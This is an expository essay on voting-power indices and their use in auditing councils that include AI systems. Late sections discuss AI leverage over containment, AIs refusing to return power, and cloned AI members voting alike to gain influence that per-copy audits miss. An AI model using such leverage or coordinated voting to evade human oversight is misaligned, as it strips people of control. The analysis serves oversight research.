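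Part of the trouble is that Shapley had in mind a prize that the players can divide among themselves. Coleman objected, in a passage that Felsenthal and Machover quote, that the usual problem in a voting body is to control what it does, not "a division of the spoils among the winners". A law against water pollution, for example, also affects the people who voted against it. Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz reply that critics have not adequately justified rejecting the index on these grounds. Owen's formula partly supports their reply, because it defines the index through the chance of being pivotal, with no prize involved, but it doesn't solve the problem of the fixed total.

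### Dividing credit

The fixed total makes much more sense when people want to divide credit for a past outcome. Some effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited money, prefer Shapley values to the simpler method of comparing what happened with what would have happened without a given person.

Comparing the outcome with and without one person can give that person too little credit. Suppose two neighbors each call the fire brigade about the same fire, and either call would have saved the house. Each gets zero credit because the other's call would have been enough, although the house would have burned down if neither had called. The Shapley value gives each of them half, because it averages over the two possible orders of calling and gives full credit to the first caller in each. Likewise, if ten factories each release enough poison to kill every fish in a river, it assigns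 each factory a tenth of the damage instead of none.

The simple comparison can also give too much credit. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. They could jointly fund a clinic that needs both donations and treats 120 patients, or each could fund a smaller project that treats 80. If they fund the clinic, each can truthfully claim credit for all 120 patients, since none would have been treated without their donation, and their claims add up to 240. Donors who want the highest personal score would therefore choose the clinic, which treats 40 fewer patients than the two smaller projects combined. With Shapley values, each donor gets credit for 60 patients at the clinic or 80 at a smaller project, so donors who want the highest score would choose the smaller projects.

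This reverses if one donor has already paid for the clinic and can't get the money back. The other donor can now add 120 patients by joining or 80 by going elsewhere, and should join. A donor who still split credit for the clinic's patients evenly would compare 60 with 80 and wrongly go elsewhere. Defenders of the Shapley value answer that an irreversible payment is part of the background, and that only people who still have a choice are players. The other donor is then the only player and gets credit for all 120.

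The reply works, but somebody must first decide who the players are, and the answer can depend heavily on that decision. If a vaccination program needs both a government and a charity, each gets half the credit. If the analyst counts the health ministry and the finance ministry separately, and the program needs both, the charity's share drops to a third even though the charity has done nothing differently. An auditor would face the same problem in deciding whether ten copies of an AI system are one player or ten.

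### Whether the axioms are justified

Shapley proved that only one value satisfies his axioms, but this is a good reason to use that value only if there are good reasons to accept all of the axioms. Felsenthal and Machover point out that Shapley and Shubik were wrong to claim in 1954 that any other way of assigning power in a committee leads to logical inconsistency. Shapley's proof depends on adding games together, and the sum of two voting rules is not a voting rule, since a group that wins under both would score 2 instead of 1.

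According to Napel, Pradeep Dubey solved this problem in 1975 by replacing additivity with a *transfer* condition. Any two voting rules can be combined into two new ones, one that passes a motion when both original rules would and one that passes it when at least one would. The condition requires each voter's power under the two new rules to add up to the same total as under the original two. For example, if A is dictator under one rule and B under the other, A's indices are 1 and 0. One new rule requires the consent of both A and B, and the other requires the consent of either. A's index is 1/2 under each, so the total is still 1.

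The Banzhaf measure also satisfies the transfer condition, symmetry and the null player axiom. It differs from the Shapley–Shubik index in the condition that fixes the total. The Shapley–Shubik index uses efficiency, while the Banzhaf measure requires the total to match the number of ways in which voters can be pivotal, suitably scaled. The axiomatic case for Shapley shares over Banzhaf's measure therefore rests on efficiency, which is the hardest of the axioms to defend for a measure of influence.

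Abizadeh and Vetta write that the axiomatic approach "has proved a failure" for both measures, because nobody has given independent reasons for accepting a whole set of axioms that picks out a single measure. They consider additivity and transfer unmotivated, and the conditions that fix the total unnecessary or ad hoc. They would rather use axioms to rule out bad measures. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) does this with five conditions on how a measure should treat voters who hold a veto. The Shapley–Shubik index fails two and the Banzhaf measure fails four, while their own measure, which gives partial credit to voters who were not pivotal, satisfies all five. This is weaker evidence for their measure than it looks, because they also chose the conditions.

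### Credit among learning agents

Machine-learning researchers often use Shapley values to estimate how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. In *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) adapt the idea to AI agents that have learned to play games together. They want to know how much an agent's actions help or hinder the others when no score is available.

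Their method uses each agent's *policy*, the probabilities with which the agent chooses among its possible actions. The *entropy* of a policy is high when the probabilities are evenly spread and low when the agent is nearly certain to do one thing. Although the agents choose their moves simultaneously, the method processes the moves one at a time in a random order. After each move, it recalculates the policies of the agents whose moves are still to come and credits the mover with any decrease in their entropy. It then averages these credits over orders and over the course of the game. Another version gives credit for consensus, meaning that two agents would act alike if they were in each other's position. The method takes only the averaging over orders from Shapley. An agent gets credit only for its effects on agents later in the order, so the credits need not add up to any fixed total.

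Selmonaj and colleagues chose certainty because they doubt that having more options is always better. In their example, one player steps on a key that unlocks a shortcut for another player. The second player gains an option and also becomes more certain about where to go. If the key had opened useless cells instead, the second player would have had more options but been no better off.

To test the method, they compared its credits with changes in the agents' own learned estimates of future reward. The two mostly agreed in a foraging game in which agents must surround an apple and lift it together. When one agent took its place beside the apple, its teammates became more certain where to stand, and everyone's expected reward rose. The results were mixed in a game of tag, where approaching predators made the prey more certain what to do, presumably because it had to run, but its expected reward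 fell. In simulated football, teammates made the player with the ball more certain what to do just before one goal, but over 50 matches neither teammates nor opponents had a noticeable average effect on that player's certainty.

The results from the game of tag are a warning against measuring human agency by certainty. An agent can become more certain because someone has helped it or cornered it, and this method would give credit in both cases. An AI assistant would also score well if its user had stopped considering alternatives and always took its first suggestion.

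## The odd-or-even vote: everyone decisive, no one able to steer

Suppose 101 people vote by secret ballot, and a proposal passes if the number of yes votes is odd. One person switching sides always changes whether that number is odd or even, so every voter is pivotal however the others vote. Each voter therefore has a Banzhaf measure of 1, the same as a dictator's.

Under the odd-or-even rule, each of the 101 voters has a measure of 1, so the total is 101. Under majority rule, each has about 0.08, and the total is about 8. O'Donnell (2008), in *Some Topics in Analysis of Boolean Functions*, interprets this total as the average number of voters who could each change the result by switching their own vote. He notes that no rule has a higher total than the odd-or-even rule. Only one other rule matches it, the one that passes a proposal when the number of yes votes is even. An AI system told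 to choose the voting rule that maximizes the sum of everyone's chances of being decisive would therefore have to pick one of these two.

### What a decisive vote is worth

A voter who wants the proposal to pass doesn't know which way to vote. If the other 100 cast an even number of yes votes, another yes passes the proposal, and if they cast an odd number, another yes defeats it. When the others vote by tossing fair coins, the two cases are equally likely, so the proposal has a 50% chance of passing whichever way this voter votes.

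Voters who join forces still can't steer the outcome if even one voter outside the group is unpredictable. Suppose 100 of the 101 voters all follow the same plan, while the last one votes by tossing a coin. The 100 can make their own number of yes votes odd or even, but the coin still decides whether the total is odd.

If everyone votes by coin toss, people under this rule get the result they voted for exactly half the time, the same as B and C when A is a dictator. The formula from the Nassau County example, in which success is (1 + β)/2, applies only to monotone rules. Here it would wrongly give them a success rate of 100%.

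The rule is also extremely sensitive to mistakes, since any single error reverses the result. O'Donnell calculates how often the announced winner differs from the true one when each vote has a small chance of being miscounted. If that chance is 1 percent, the outcome is wrong 1 percent of the time under a dictatorship and about 6 percent of the time under majority rule with a large electorate. Under the odd-or-even rule with 101 voters, it is wrong more than 43 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from a coin toss.

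A voter can steer the outcome if the others are predictable enough. Suppose each of m other people independently votes yes with probability p. The chance that they cast an even number of yes votes, minus the chance that they cast an odd number, is (1 − 2p)^m. If the remaining voter votes yes instead of no, the proposal's chance of passing changes by this amount.

| Chance that each other person votes yes | Majority, 3 voters | Odd-or-even, 3 voters | Odd-or-even, 101 voters |
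|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.04 | about 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.64 | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

When the other voters are predictable, a vote is less useful under majority rule, because they rarely split evenly, but more useful under the odd-or-even rule, because the voter can work out whether their total is likely to be odd or even. With 101 voters, though, the others have to be almost certain to vote a particular way before this makes a noticeable difference. The Banzhaf measure is 1 in every row of both odd-or-even columns.

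### Shapley values for an odd and an even number of voters

The Shapley–Shubik index assumes that in each order of joining, exactly one voter turns a losing group into a winning one, but with three voters here, two do. The first makes the group win, the second makes it lose, and the third makes it win again. The general Shapley value still applies and credits them with +1, −1 and +1. Each voter is equally likely to come first, second or third, so each gets (1 − 1 + 1)/3 = 1/3, the same share as under majority or unanimity.

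With four voters the credits are +1, −1, +1 and −1, which average to zero. Each voter is pivotal in every combination of votes, yet has the same value as North Hempstead's supervisor, whose vote could never change anything. Each voter's value is 1/n when the number of voters, n, is odd and 0 when it is even, so adding one person to an electorate of 101 reduces everyone's value from 1/101 to 0.

The four voters each get zero because the efficiency axiom requires the values to add up to whatever the whole group produces when everyone votes yes. Four is an even number, so the proposal fails and the total to divide is zero. The zero doesn't reflect the voters' inability to steer, since three voters can't steer either and each gets 1/3.

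### "I have an answer" and "I have a plan"

The Banzhaf measure goes wrong here because it reflects what a voter could do after learning how everyone else had voted. Game theory has two definitions of what a group can achieve, and they differ on this point. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, distinguished them by the order of "there is" and "for every":

- A group is *α-effective* for a result if there is a joint action that secures it for every action by the others.
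- A group is *β-effective* for a result if for every action by the others there is a joint action that secures it.

An α-effective group can say, "We have an action that works whatever they do." A β-effective group can say only, "Whatever they do, we have an answer." Aumann's definitions concern the payoffs that a group can obtain for its members. *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, which Moulin and Peleg published in 1982, instead asks which sets of outcomes each group in a committee can force. Write s for the group's joint action, t for the actions of everyone else, and o(s, t) for the outcome. In symbols, the group is

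- α-effective for a set of outcomes X if ∃s ∀t: o(s, t) ∈ X
- β-effective for X if ∀t ∃s: o(s, t) ∈ X.

The first formula is still standard in logics of group ability, including the one in *Beyond Ability* (2026). The table applies both formulas to voter A acting alone.

| Rule | What A can secure by α | What A can secure by β |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | neither outcome | neither outcome |
| Unanimity | no | no |
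| Dictatorship of A | either outcome | either outcome |
| Odd-or-even | neither outcome | either outcome |

A voter who is pivotal in every combination of votes is β-effective for both outcomes. Under the odd-or-even rule, this is true of all three voters. Whatever B and C vote, A has a vote that makes the outcome yes, and whatever A and C vote, B has a vote that makes it no. A and B can't both succeed in the same ballot. Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, calls a system *regular* if no group can secure a result while everybody outside the group can secure the opposite. α-effectivity is always regular, because if two opposing groups each had a plan that worked whatever the other did, both outcomes would have to occur at once.

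The two definitions agree on the other three rules because those rules are monotone, meaning that changing a vote from no to yes never changes the outcome from yes to no. Suppose that, however everyone else votes, a group can respond in a way that produces a yes. Then the group will also get a yes if all its members vote yes, so it doesn't need to know how the others voted. The same argument works for no.

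### Whoever moves last

If the voters announce their votes in turn, the last one hears all the others and picks the outcome, which makes that voter a dictator even though the rule hasn't changed. The others no longer have any say in the result, although changing any one of their votes, with all the other votes held fixed, would still have reversed it.

Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, gives an example with the same structure. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue shirt, and each has the right to choose which to wear. If they dress at the same time, neither can make sure that the shirts match. If one dresses after seeing the other's shirt, that person can decide whether the shirts match. Both still have the right to choose their own shirt, but the person who dresses second has gained a power that this right doesn't include. Peleg concludes that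 dressing in turn doesn't faithfully carry out the original arrangement of rights.

In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies* (2026), Newman, Gerding and colleagues turn this point into a formal logic. Their formulas specify the order in which people choose, and each person knows the choices of everyone earlier in the order. In one example, a player wins by matching an opponent's move, so the player can guarantee a win by moving second but not by moving at the same time. Newman and colleagues show that moving later never reduces what a group can guarantee, and that knowing the earlier player's strategy is equivalent to moving second. An auditor who reads only the voting rule would miss both advantages. Under the odd-or-even rule, a machine that could read everyone else's ballots before casting its own would control the outcome.

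When people play the same game over and over, they can respond to how others have behaved. Aumann showed that β-effectivity identifies which payoffs are stable when the game is repeated endlessly, which gave him a reason to take the concept seriously. But players can learn only each other's habits from past rounds, so they can't predict the next vote of someone who tosses a fair coin every time.

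The two definitions agree in two-person games if players may choose at random and the payoffs are averages. In the two-person odd-or-even game, a player who tosses a coin guarantees a one-half chance of each outcome, and an opponent who tosses a coin can keep the player from doing better. The player's extra power disappears because the player must now respond to the odds of the opponent's toss without seeing how the coin landed.

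α-effectivity has problems of its own. It gives a voter under majority rule nothing, just as it gives an odd-or-even voter nothing, even though the majority voter can raise the chance of the preferred outcome from one in four to three in four. It also hides what a powerful player leaves to others. Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026), in *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers*, describe two AI-driven robots that control a warehouse gate. The senior robot can open the gate, close it, or leave the decision to the junior robot. If the delegation mechanism breaks, so that choosing to delegate always closes the gate, both robots keep exactly the same α-powers. The senior robot could already force either result, and the junior robot could never guarantee anything. An auditor who checked only guarantees would not notice if a system lost its ability to hand decisions back to a person.

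Chen and colleagues propose recording the exact set of outcomes that each action leaves open. This detects the broken delegation, but it doesn't separate majority rule from the odd-or-even rule for a single voter, since either vote leaves both outcomes possible under both rules. Telling the two rules apart requires probabilities.

### Powers that add up to too much

Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project mentored by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, proposes a measure that does use probabilities. Earlier work by Turner on a single agent used POWER, in capitals, for an agent's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Roughly, it is the reward that the agent could expect by acting as well as possible, averaged over many goals that the agent might have. With several agents, the answer depends on what the others do. Stavrianos therefore fixes everyone's strategy,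 meaning how each player chooses actions, and asks how well each player could do against the strategies of the rest:

POWERᵢ = average over i's possible goals of [the highest expected reward that i can get, given the others' strategies].

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, so one player's gain is another's loss. The main theorem says that the players' powers in such a game add up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player could do better by being the only one to change strategy.

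A player's power is at least their expected reward under the current strategies, because they could keep their current strategy. These expected rewards add up to c, so the powers add up to at least c. If the powers add up to exactly c, each player's power must equal their expected reward, which means that everyone is already doing as well as possible.

In the two-person odd-or-even game, better known as matching pennies, each player votes yes or no. One gets 1 point if the number of yes votes is even, and the other gets 1 point if it is odd, so the rewards always add up to 1. If both always vote yes, the player who wants an even number wins and can keep winning by voting yes, so that player's power is 1. The other could win by switching to no, so that player's power is also 1, and the total is 2. If each votes yes 60 percent of the time, the first player could win 60 percent of the time by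 always voting yes, and the second could do the same by always voting no, so the total is 1.2. In the only equilibrium, both toss fair coins, each player's power is 1/2, and the total is 1.

With fixed votes, total power counts one point twice, because the winner has the point and the loser could take it by exploiting the winner's predictable vote. Stavrianos concludes more generally that as players get better at a competitive game, their total power tends to fall, because each has fewer opportunities to profit from the others' mistakes.

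One commenter thought this obvious, since in a constant-sum game better play by one side naturally leaves less for the other. Turner, who had first expected the total to stay constant whatever the players did, replied that it had been a surprise. The commenter's more serious objection was that an analyst must know everyone else's strategy before calculating anyone's power, and the formula doesn't help find those strategies. Turner also pointed out that the measure leaves out the advantage of committing first. The odd-or-even rule favours whoever goes last, but going first can be better in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and one who visibly tears off the steering wheel forces the other to swerve.

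### Repairing the measure

A simple way to exclude the odd-or-even rule is to consider only monotone rules. O'Donnell explains that under these rules the Banzhaf measures add up to the average margin, which is the winning side's votes minus the losing side's. For any combination of votes, that margin is largest when the side with more votes wins, so with an odd number of voters, majority rule has the highest total of all monotone rules. With three voters, the average margin is 3/2 under majority rule and 3/4 under unanimity, where two yes votes can lose to a single no. Under the odd-or-even rule, the Banzhaf measures add up to 3, but the winning side has, on average, no more votes than the losing side.

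The proof that Shapley–Shubik indices add up to 1 used a link between how likely voters are to be pivotal and how fast the chance of a yes outcome rises as voters become more likely to vote yes. Minzer (2021), in *Topics in Combinatorics*, proves this link, called the *Russo–Margulis lemma*, for monotone rules. It fails for the odd-or-even rule, which is not monotone. If each of 101 voters goes from a 50 percent to a 60 percent chance of voting yes, the chance of a yes outcome rises from 50 percent to about 98 percent under majority rule, but by less than 10⁻⁷⁰ under the odd-or-even rule.

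Requiring monotonicity would work well enough for ballots, but many collective outcomes involve choices, such as shirt color, that have no yes or no side. The requirement also excludes some people who can steer. If a committee always did the opposite of what one member recommended, that member could get any result by recommending the reverse. The odd-or-even voter can't steer because the direction in which a vote pushes the outcome depends on the other votes.

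A more direct fix is to measure steering as the change in the chance of a yes outcome when a person votes yes instead of no. Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004), in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, call a closely related quantity a voter's *effect*. The results below assume that everyone else votes by tossing a fair coin.

| Rule | Voter | Chance of being pivotal | Shapley value | Effect |
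|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | each | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Unanimity | each | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Dictatorship | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dictatorship | B or C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd-or-even | each | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

If people vote independently, a voter's effect equals their pivotality under every monotone rule. Under the odd-or-even rule, a yes vote causes a yes outcome in half the cases and prevents one in the other half, so its average effect is zero.

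Häggström and colleagues define a person's effect by comparing the elections in which that person votes yes with those in which the same person votes no. This comparison is misleading when votes are related. If everyone always votes alike, each person has an effect of 1 under majority rule, although with three or more voters nobody is pivotal. Someone who votes for the favorite in the polls also has a large effect, as does an observer without a vote who persuades the committee, though the observer's influence is real. Häggström and colleagues accept that the number can't be used to tell the follower from the persuader. To measure steering, an analyst has to work out what would happen if the person's vote changed while the causes of everyone else's votes stayed the same. This requires a model of who affects whom, as well as records of past votes. Empowerment, which measures influence in bits,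 has the same requirement.

Even a correct measure of individual steering can't distinguish the odd-or-even rule from a rule that passes every proposal regardless of the votes. Each voter's effect is 0 under both rules, so the effects also add up to 0. But under the odd-or-even rule, three people who trust one another can agree on their votes beforehand and get whatever result they want, which they could never do if the result were fixed.

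The theorem on POWER suggests another repair, which is to evaluate power only at an equilibrium. That works for matching pennies, which has just one, but with other goals the odd-or-even rule can have several. Suppose three voters, A, B and C, each privately want yes or no with equal chance. It is an equilibrium for each to vote for what they want, because nobody can do better than an even chance of getting their way. It is also an equilibrium for B and C to always vote yes, whatever they want, and for A to decide the outcome, since three yes votes pass a proposal and two defeat it. B and C have no reason to change, because they don't know what A wants and would still have an even chance. In this second equilibrium A is a dictator with power 1, and B and C each have 1/2, which is what they would get by luck.

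Common goals don't remove the problem. Stavrianos suspects that when all players have identical rewards, their total power is as high as it can be. This can't be true of every equilibrium. For example, two people might both want an even number of yes votes but each decide their vote by tossing a coin. Neither can then raise the chance of success above one half by changing only their own vote, although they would always succeed if both voted yes.

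Measuring steering under uncertainty seems the best of these repairs, because it applies to outcomes of any kind and corrects the actual fault. However, it requires someone to supply the probabilities.

### Who would use such a rule

O'Donnell remarks that the odd-or-even rule "seems unlikely to have ever been used in an actual election", but an AI system searching for arrangements with a high score is not limited to rules that parliaments have tried. People also often produce odd-or-even outcomes without voting. When two pedestrians meet on a narrow pavement, each steps towards the wall or towards the road. They block each other if they choose the same side and pass otherwise. Either could have avoided a collision by stepping the other way, but neither knew beforehand which way to step.

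Computers on a network sometimes need to agree on a random bit, in effect a shared coin toss, even though some of them may be faulty or under an attacker's control. The natural method is for each computer to broadcast a random bit, with the result depending on whether the number of ones is odd or even. If all the bits arrived at the same moment, one honest computer would be enough to keep the result fair, for the same reason that one coin-tossing voter can frustrate the other 100. In practice, messages arrive at different times. *Fault-Tolerant Leader Election and Collective Coin-Flipping* rejects the method because the last computer to broadcast can receive all the other bits before choosing its own.

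Designers of these protocols want the Banzhaf measures to be low. In *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values* (1985), Ben-Or and Linial studied how to limit the bias that unfair players can introduce, and found voting schemes that are considerably more robust than majority rule. If 101 computers take a majority vote on random bits, a computer that waits to hear the others' bits can change the result only when those bits are tied, which happens 8 percent of the time. Under the odd-or-even rule, it can change the result every time. *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection* (2025) proves new limits on what such protocols can achieve when the attacker has unlimited computing power.

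When n players choose between two equally likely outcomes, at least one player's influence must be at least a constant times (log n)/n, according to a theorem that Minzer presents. For large n, this rules out keeping every player's influence down to 1/n. O'Donnell describes a rule that matches this bound up to a constant factor. It divides the players into small groups, called tribes, and the outcome is yes if every member of at least one tribe votes yes.

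## A council with vetoes and AI members: decisive coalitions and control of the agenda

Suppose a council of five can act only if all its members vote yes. Each member can stop any proposal, but needs the other four to pass one. The Banzhaf measure combines these two facts in one figure. A member is pivotal only if the other four all vote yes, which is 1 of the 16 ways they can vote. Each member's measure is therefore 1/16. If the council decided by majority, each member's measure would be 6/16.

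Coleman measures a member's power to prevent action separately from the power to initiate it. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, recommends using both, together with Coleman's measure of how easily a body can act at all, to choose the voting rules of bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. A five-member council can vote in 32 ways, and under unanimity a motion passes in only one of them, so the council's *power to act* is 1/32. Any member could have stopped that motion, so each has a power to prevent of 1. A given member could have reversed only one of the 31 failures, the one in which the other four voted yes, so each member's power to initiate is 1/31.

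Leech shows that a member's Banzhaf measure is twice the product of the member's power to prevent action and the council's power to act. Here that is 2 × 1 × 1/32 = 1/16. Each member can block any action, but their measure is low because the council so rarely acts.

Coleman also considered the opposite arrangement, in which any one member can act for everyone, for example by raising a fire alarm. The alarm stays off only if none of the five members raises it.

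| Rule for five members | Power to act | Power to prevent | Power to initiate | Banzhaf measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 1/32 | 1 | 1/31 | 1/16 |
| Majority | 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Any one member can act | 31/32 | 1/31 | 1 | 1/16 |
| Dictatorship (the dictator) | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the five members has a Banzhaf measure of 1/16 and a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/5 under both unanimity and the fire-alarm rule. But if one member were an AI system, it could stop the council from acting under unanimity, while under the fire-alarm rule it could commit the other four to something they all oppose. *The topology of simple games* (2025) calls a member who can block every motion a *vetoer*, one who can pass any motion alone a *passer*, and one who can do both a dictator.

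Under majority rule the powers to prevent and to initiate are the same, so measuring them separately is mainly useful for bodies with other thresholds. *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) does so only for the election of the president, which needed 60 percent of the votes. Leech's main example is the United States at the IMF, where it has more than 15 percent of the votes and some important decisions need 85 percent. Its power to prevent these decisions is 1, but it still has to find many allies to pass one.

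*Beyond Ability* makes a similar distinction without probabilities. It sorts a person or group into one of four classes, according to whether they can force a proposition to be true, force it to be false, do both or do neither. The paper applies this to AI containment. An AI system that can single-handedly prevent a security breach has leverage, even if it can't force one, because it can threaten to withhold its help. A designer who checks only whether the system can force a breach would miss this.

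### How much a veto should count for

Abizadeh and Vetta propose five postulates for veto-holders, whom they call *blockers*. Two of the postulates are about members who merge into a bloc and always vote as one. The *strong subadditivity* postulate requires that a bloc with at least one blocker have no more power than its members had in total before they merged. The weak version requires this only if every member of the bloc is a blocker. The reasoning is that bloc members lose the freedom to vote differently from each other, and when a blocker votes no, the motion fails anyway, so the other members' votes add nothing.

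The Banzhaf measure fails both versions. Five veto-holders have 1/16 each, or 5/16 in total, but if they merge, the bloc is a dictator with a measure of 1. The Shapley–Shubik index satisfies the weak version and fails the strong one. Suppose three members have 2, 1 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 3. The largest member has a veto and an index of 2/3, and the others have 1/6 each. If the largest merges with one of the others, the bloc can pass or block anything, so its index is 1, up from the 5/6 the two had together.

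Both results seem defensible. When five veto-holders become a single voter, the chance that a motion passes rises from 1/32 to 1/2, so the bloc can do more than its members could separately. Abizadeh and Vetta themselves accept that blocs in general can gain power by merging, and give a unanimity rule for three voters as an example. They then use the same example to show that the Banzhaf measure violates the weak postulate for blockers.

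The *minimum-power* postulates require that if k people who include a blocker can pass a motion together, that blocker has at least 1/k of a dictator's power. The weak version applies only when all k are blockers. In the council of five, the minimum is 1/5. The Shapley–Shubik index gives exactly 1/5, but the Banzhaf measure gives only 1/16. With ten veto-holders, the minimum is 1/10 and the Banzhaf measure gives 1/512.

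Abizadeh and Vetta's own measure gives each of the five members 0.225, because when several members vote no, each gets partial credit for stopping the motion even though none was pivotal. A member who wants to know how likely their vote is to change the result should use 1/16, but that figure is a poor guide to how much protection a veto gives, since a member who votes no is certain to stop the motion.

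Under the *added-blocker* postulate, if a body gives a newcomer a veto and otherwise keeps its rules, the existing members' power to help pass motions should stay in the same proportions, because the veto affects them all alike. The Shapley–Shubik index violates this postulate in the example with 2, 1 and 1 votes. The largest member has four times the index of each of the others before the newcomer arrives, and five times afterwards. A mirror-image condition applies to a newcomer who can pass any motion alone.

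| Postulate | Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik | Abizadeh and Vetta's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong subadditivity | fails | fails | satisfies |
| Weak subadditivity | fails | satisfies | satisfies |
| Strong minimum power | fails | satisfies | satisfies |
| Weak minimum power | fails | satisfies | satisfies |
| Added blocker | satisfies | fails | satisfies |

### Counting the groups that can decide

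Another approach is to list the groups that can decide something, called decisive coalitions, and look at who belongs to them. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Moon and Boudreaux of RAND, an American research institute, do this for bodies that include AI systems. They want to detect the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Their model comes from social choice theory, which *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes as the study of how to combine voters' possibly conflicting preferences into a compromise. Boudreaux explains in a RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), that they added AI systems to groups of human decision-makers and counted the humans and AIs in the decisive coalitions.

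A decisive coalition is a group that can secure an outcome whatever everyone else does. It is *minimal* if it loses that power when any member leaves. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. The table counts the smallest groups of five voters that can secure either result, yes or no.

| Rule for five voters | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Coalitions that include a given voter |
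|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 10 | 3 | 6 of 10 |
| Unanimity | 1 | 5 | 1 of 1 |
| Dictatorship | 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 for the dictator, none for the others |

Majority rule has ten minimal winning coalitions, one for each way to choose three people from five. A list of these coalitions also shows whether any member is a vetoer or a dictator. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes*, a 2025 paper on voting power, defines a vetoer as someone who belongs to every winning coalition, and a dictator as someone who alone forms the only minimal winning coalition.

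In the end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They offer this as a reference point for monitoring the loss of human agency. Taken literally, the description also fits a council where five people each hold a veto and no machine has any say, because all five together are the only minimal coalition that can secure either result. The number of minimal coalitions therefore can't distinguish a council that has lost control to AI from one in which every person must consent.

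A single decisive coalition of five people is very different in size and composition from one made up of a single AI system. Boudreaux's reasons for thinking the end state irreversible also assume that AIs are in control. The AIs might refuse to give power back, people might by then lack the skills to take it back, and removing AI systems from many institutions at once would be costly. The first reason has a human counterpart, though, because one person can keep a unanimity rule in place forever if changing it also needs everyone's consent.

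Three of the four test rules for three voters fit the literal description of the end state.

| Rule for three voters | Smallest groups that can secure yes | Smallest groups that can secure no |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | any two voters | any two voters |
| Unanimity | all three | any one voter |
| Dictatorship of A | A | A |
| Odd-or-even | all three | all three |

The same groups can secure a yes under unanimity and the odd-or-even rule, but each voter has a veto only under unanimity. An audit of decisive coalitions should therefore list both the groups that can secure a yes and those that can secure a no.

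According to Moon and Boudreaux, AI can reduce human agency in three ways. One is *disenfranchisement*, in which fewer humans take part in decisions. Suppose two members of a five-person council lose their seats, and the remaining three decide by majority. Each remaining member's Banzhaf measure rises from 3/8 to 1/2, so an auditor who checked only those members would report that their influence had grown. The number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three, and their size falls from three to two, which at least shows that fewer people now have to agree.

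In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. The third route is *agenda control*, in which an AI system shapes the options humans can consider. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider setting a minimum level of human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. They also want organizations to track coalitions over time, because individual changes may not look alarming, and to check whether human decision-making could be restored if necessary.

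Requiring a minimum number of humans in every winning coalition may not be enough. Suppose five people still decide by majority, but the council also gives an AI reviewer a veto. Every coalition that can pass a motion still contains at least three people, so the council would meet a requirement for three humans. But every such coalition also includes the AI, which could therefore block any of the 16 combinations of votes, out of 64, that pass a motion. Its power to prevent is 1 and its Banzhaf measure is 1/2. Each person's Banzhaf measure halves to 3/16. Their power to prevent stays at 3/8, but their power to initiate falls from 3/8 to 1/8. A better rule would also require that some coalition made up entirely of humans be able to pass a motion.

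### Two AI members that vote alike

The number of AI members matters less than whether they vote independently. The following example uses the same kind of council as Moon and Boudreaux but is not taken from their work. Three people (A, B and C) and two AI systems decide by majority. If all five vote independently, with equal chances of yes and no, A is pivotal when the other four split two against two. This happens in 6 of the 16 ways they can vote, so A's Banzhaf measure is 0.375, the same as on an all-human council of the same size.

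Now suppose the two AI systems are copies of one model and always vote alike. A's chance of being pivotal has two parts:

- If the AIs vote yes, A decides the result only if B and C both vote no, which has a probability of 1/4.
- If the AIs vote no, A decides it only if B and C both vote yes, which also has a probability of 1/4.

The AIs are equally likely to vote either way, so A's chance is 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/4. The pair acts as one member with two votes and decides the result unless all three people agree. They agree in 2 of the 8 ways they can vote, so the pair's measure is 6/8, or 0.75.

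Each person has lost a third of their influence, even though the rule and the number of AI members are the same as before. An auditor who checked each AI separately, imagining that only one copy switched its vote, would get 0.375 for each, the same as if they voted independently. To find the problem, the auditor has to consider both copies switching at once.

The pair gains influence by voting alike according to the Shapley–Shubik index, but not according to the Banzhaf measure. The AIs' Banzhaf measures total 0.75 whether they vote independently or alike. Their combined Shapley–Shubik index rises from 2/5 to 1/2, while each person's falls from 1/5 to 1/6. *Voting power and voting blocs*, which studies blocs in an imaginary 100-member legislature, argues against using the Shapley–Shubik index for this purpose, though the index does at least show correctly that the people have lost influence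 here.

Moon and Boudreaux's metrics also change if the auditor treats the AI pair as a single member. The official membership list gives ten minimal coalitions, but counting the pair as one member leaves four: the three people together, or the pair with any one of them.

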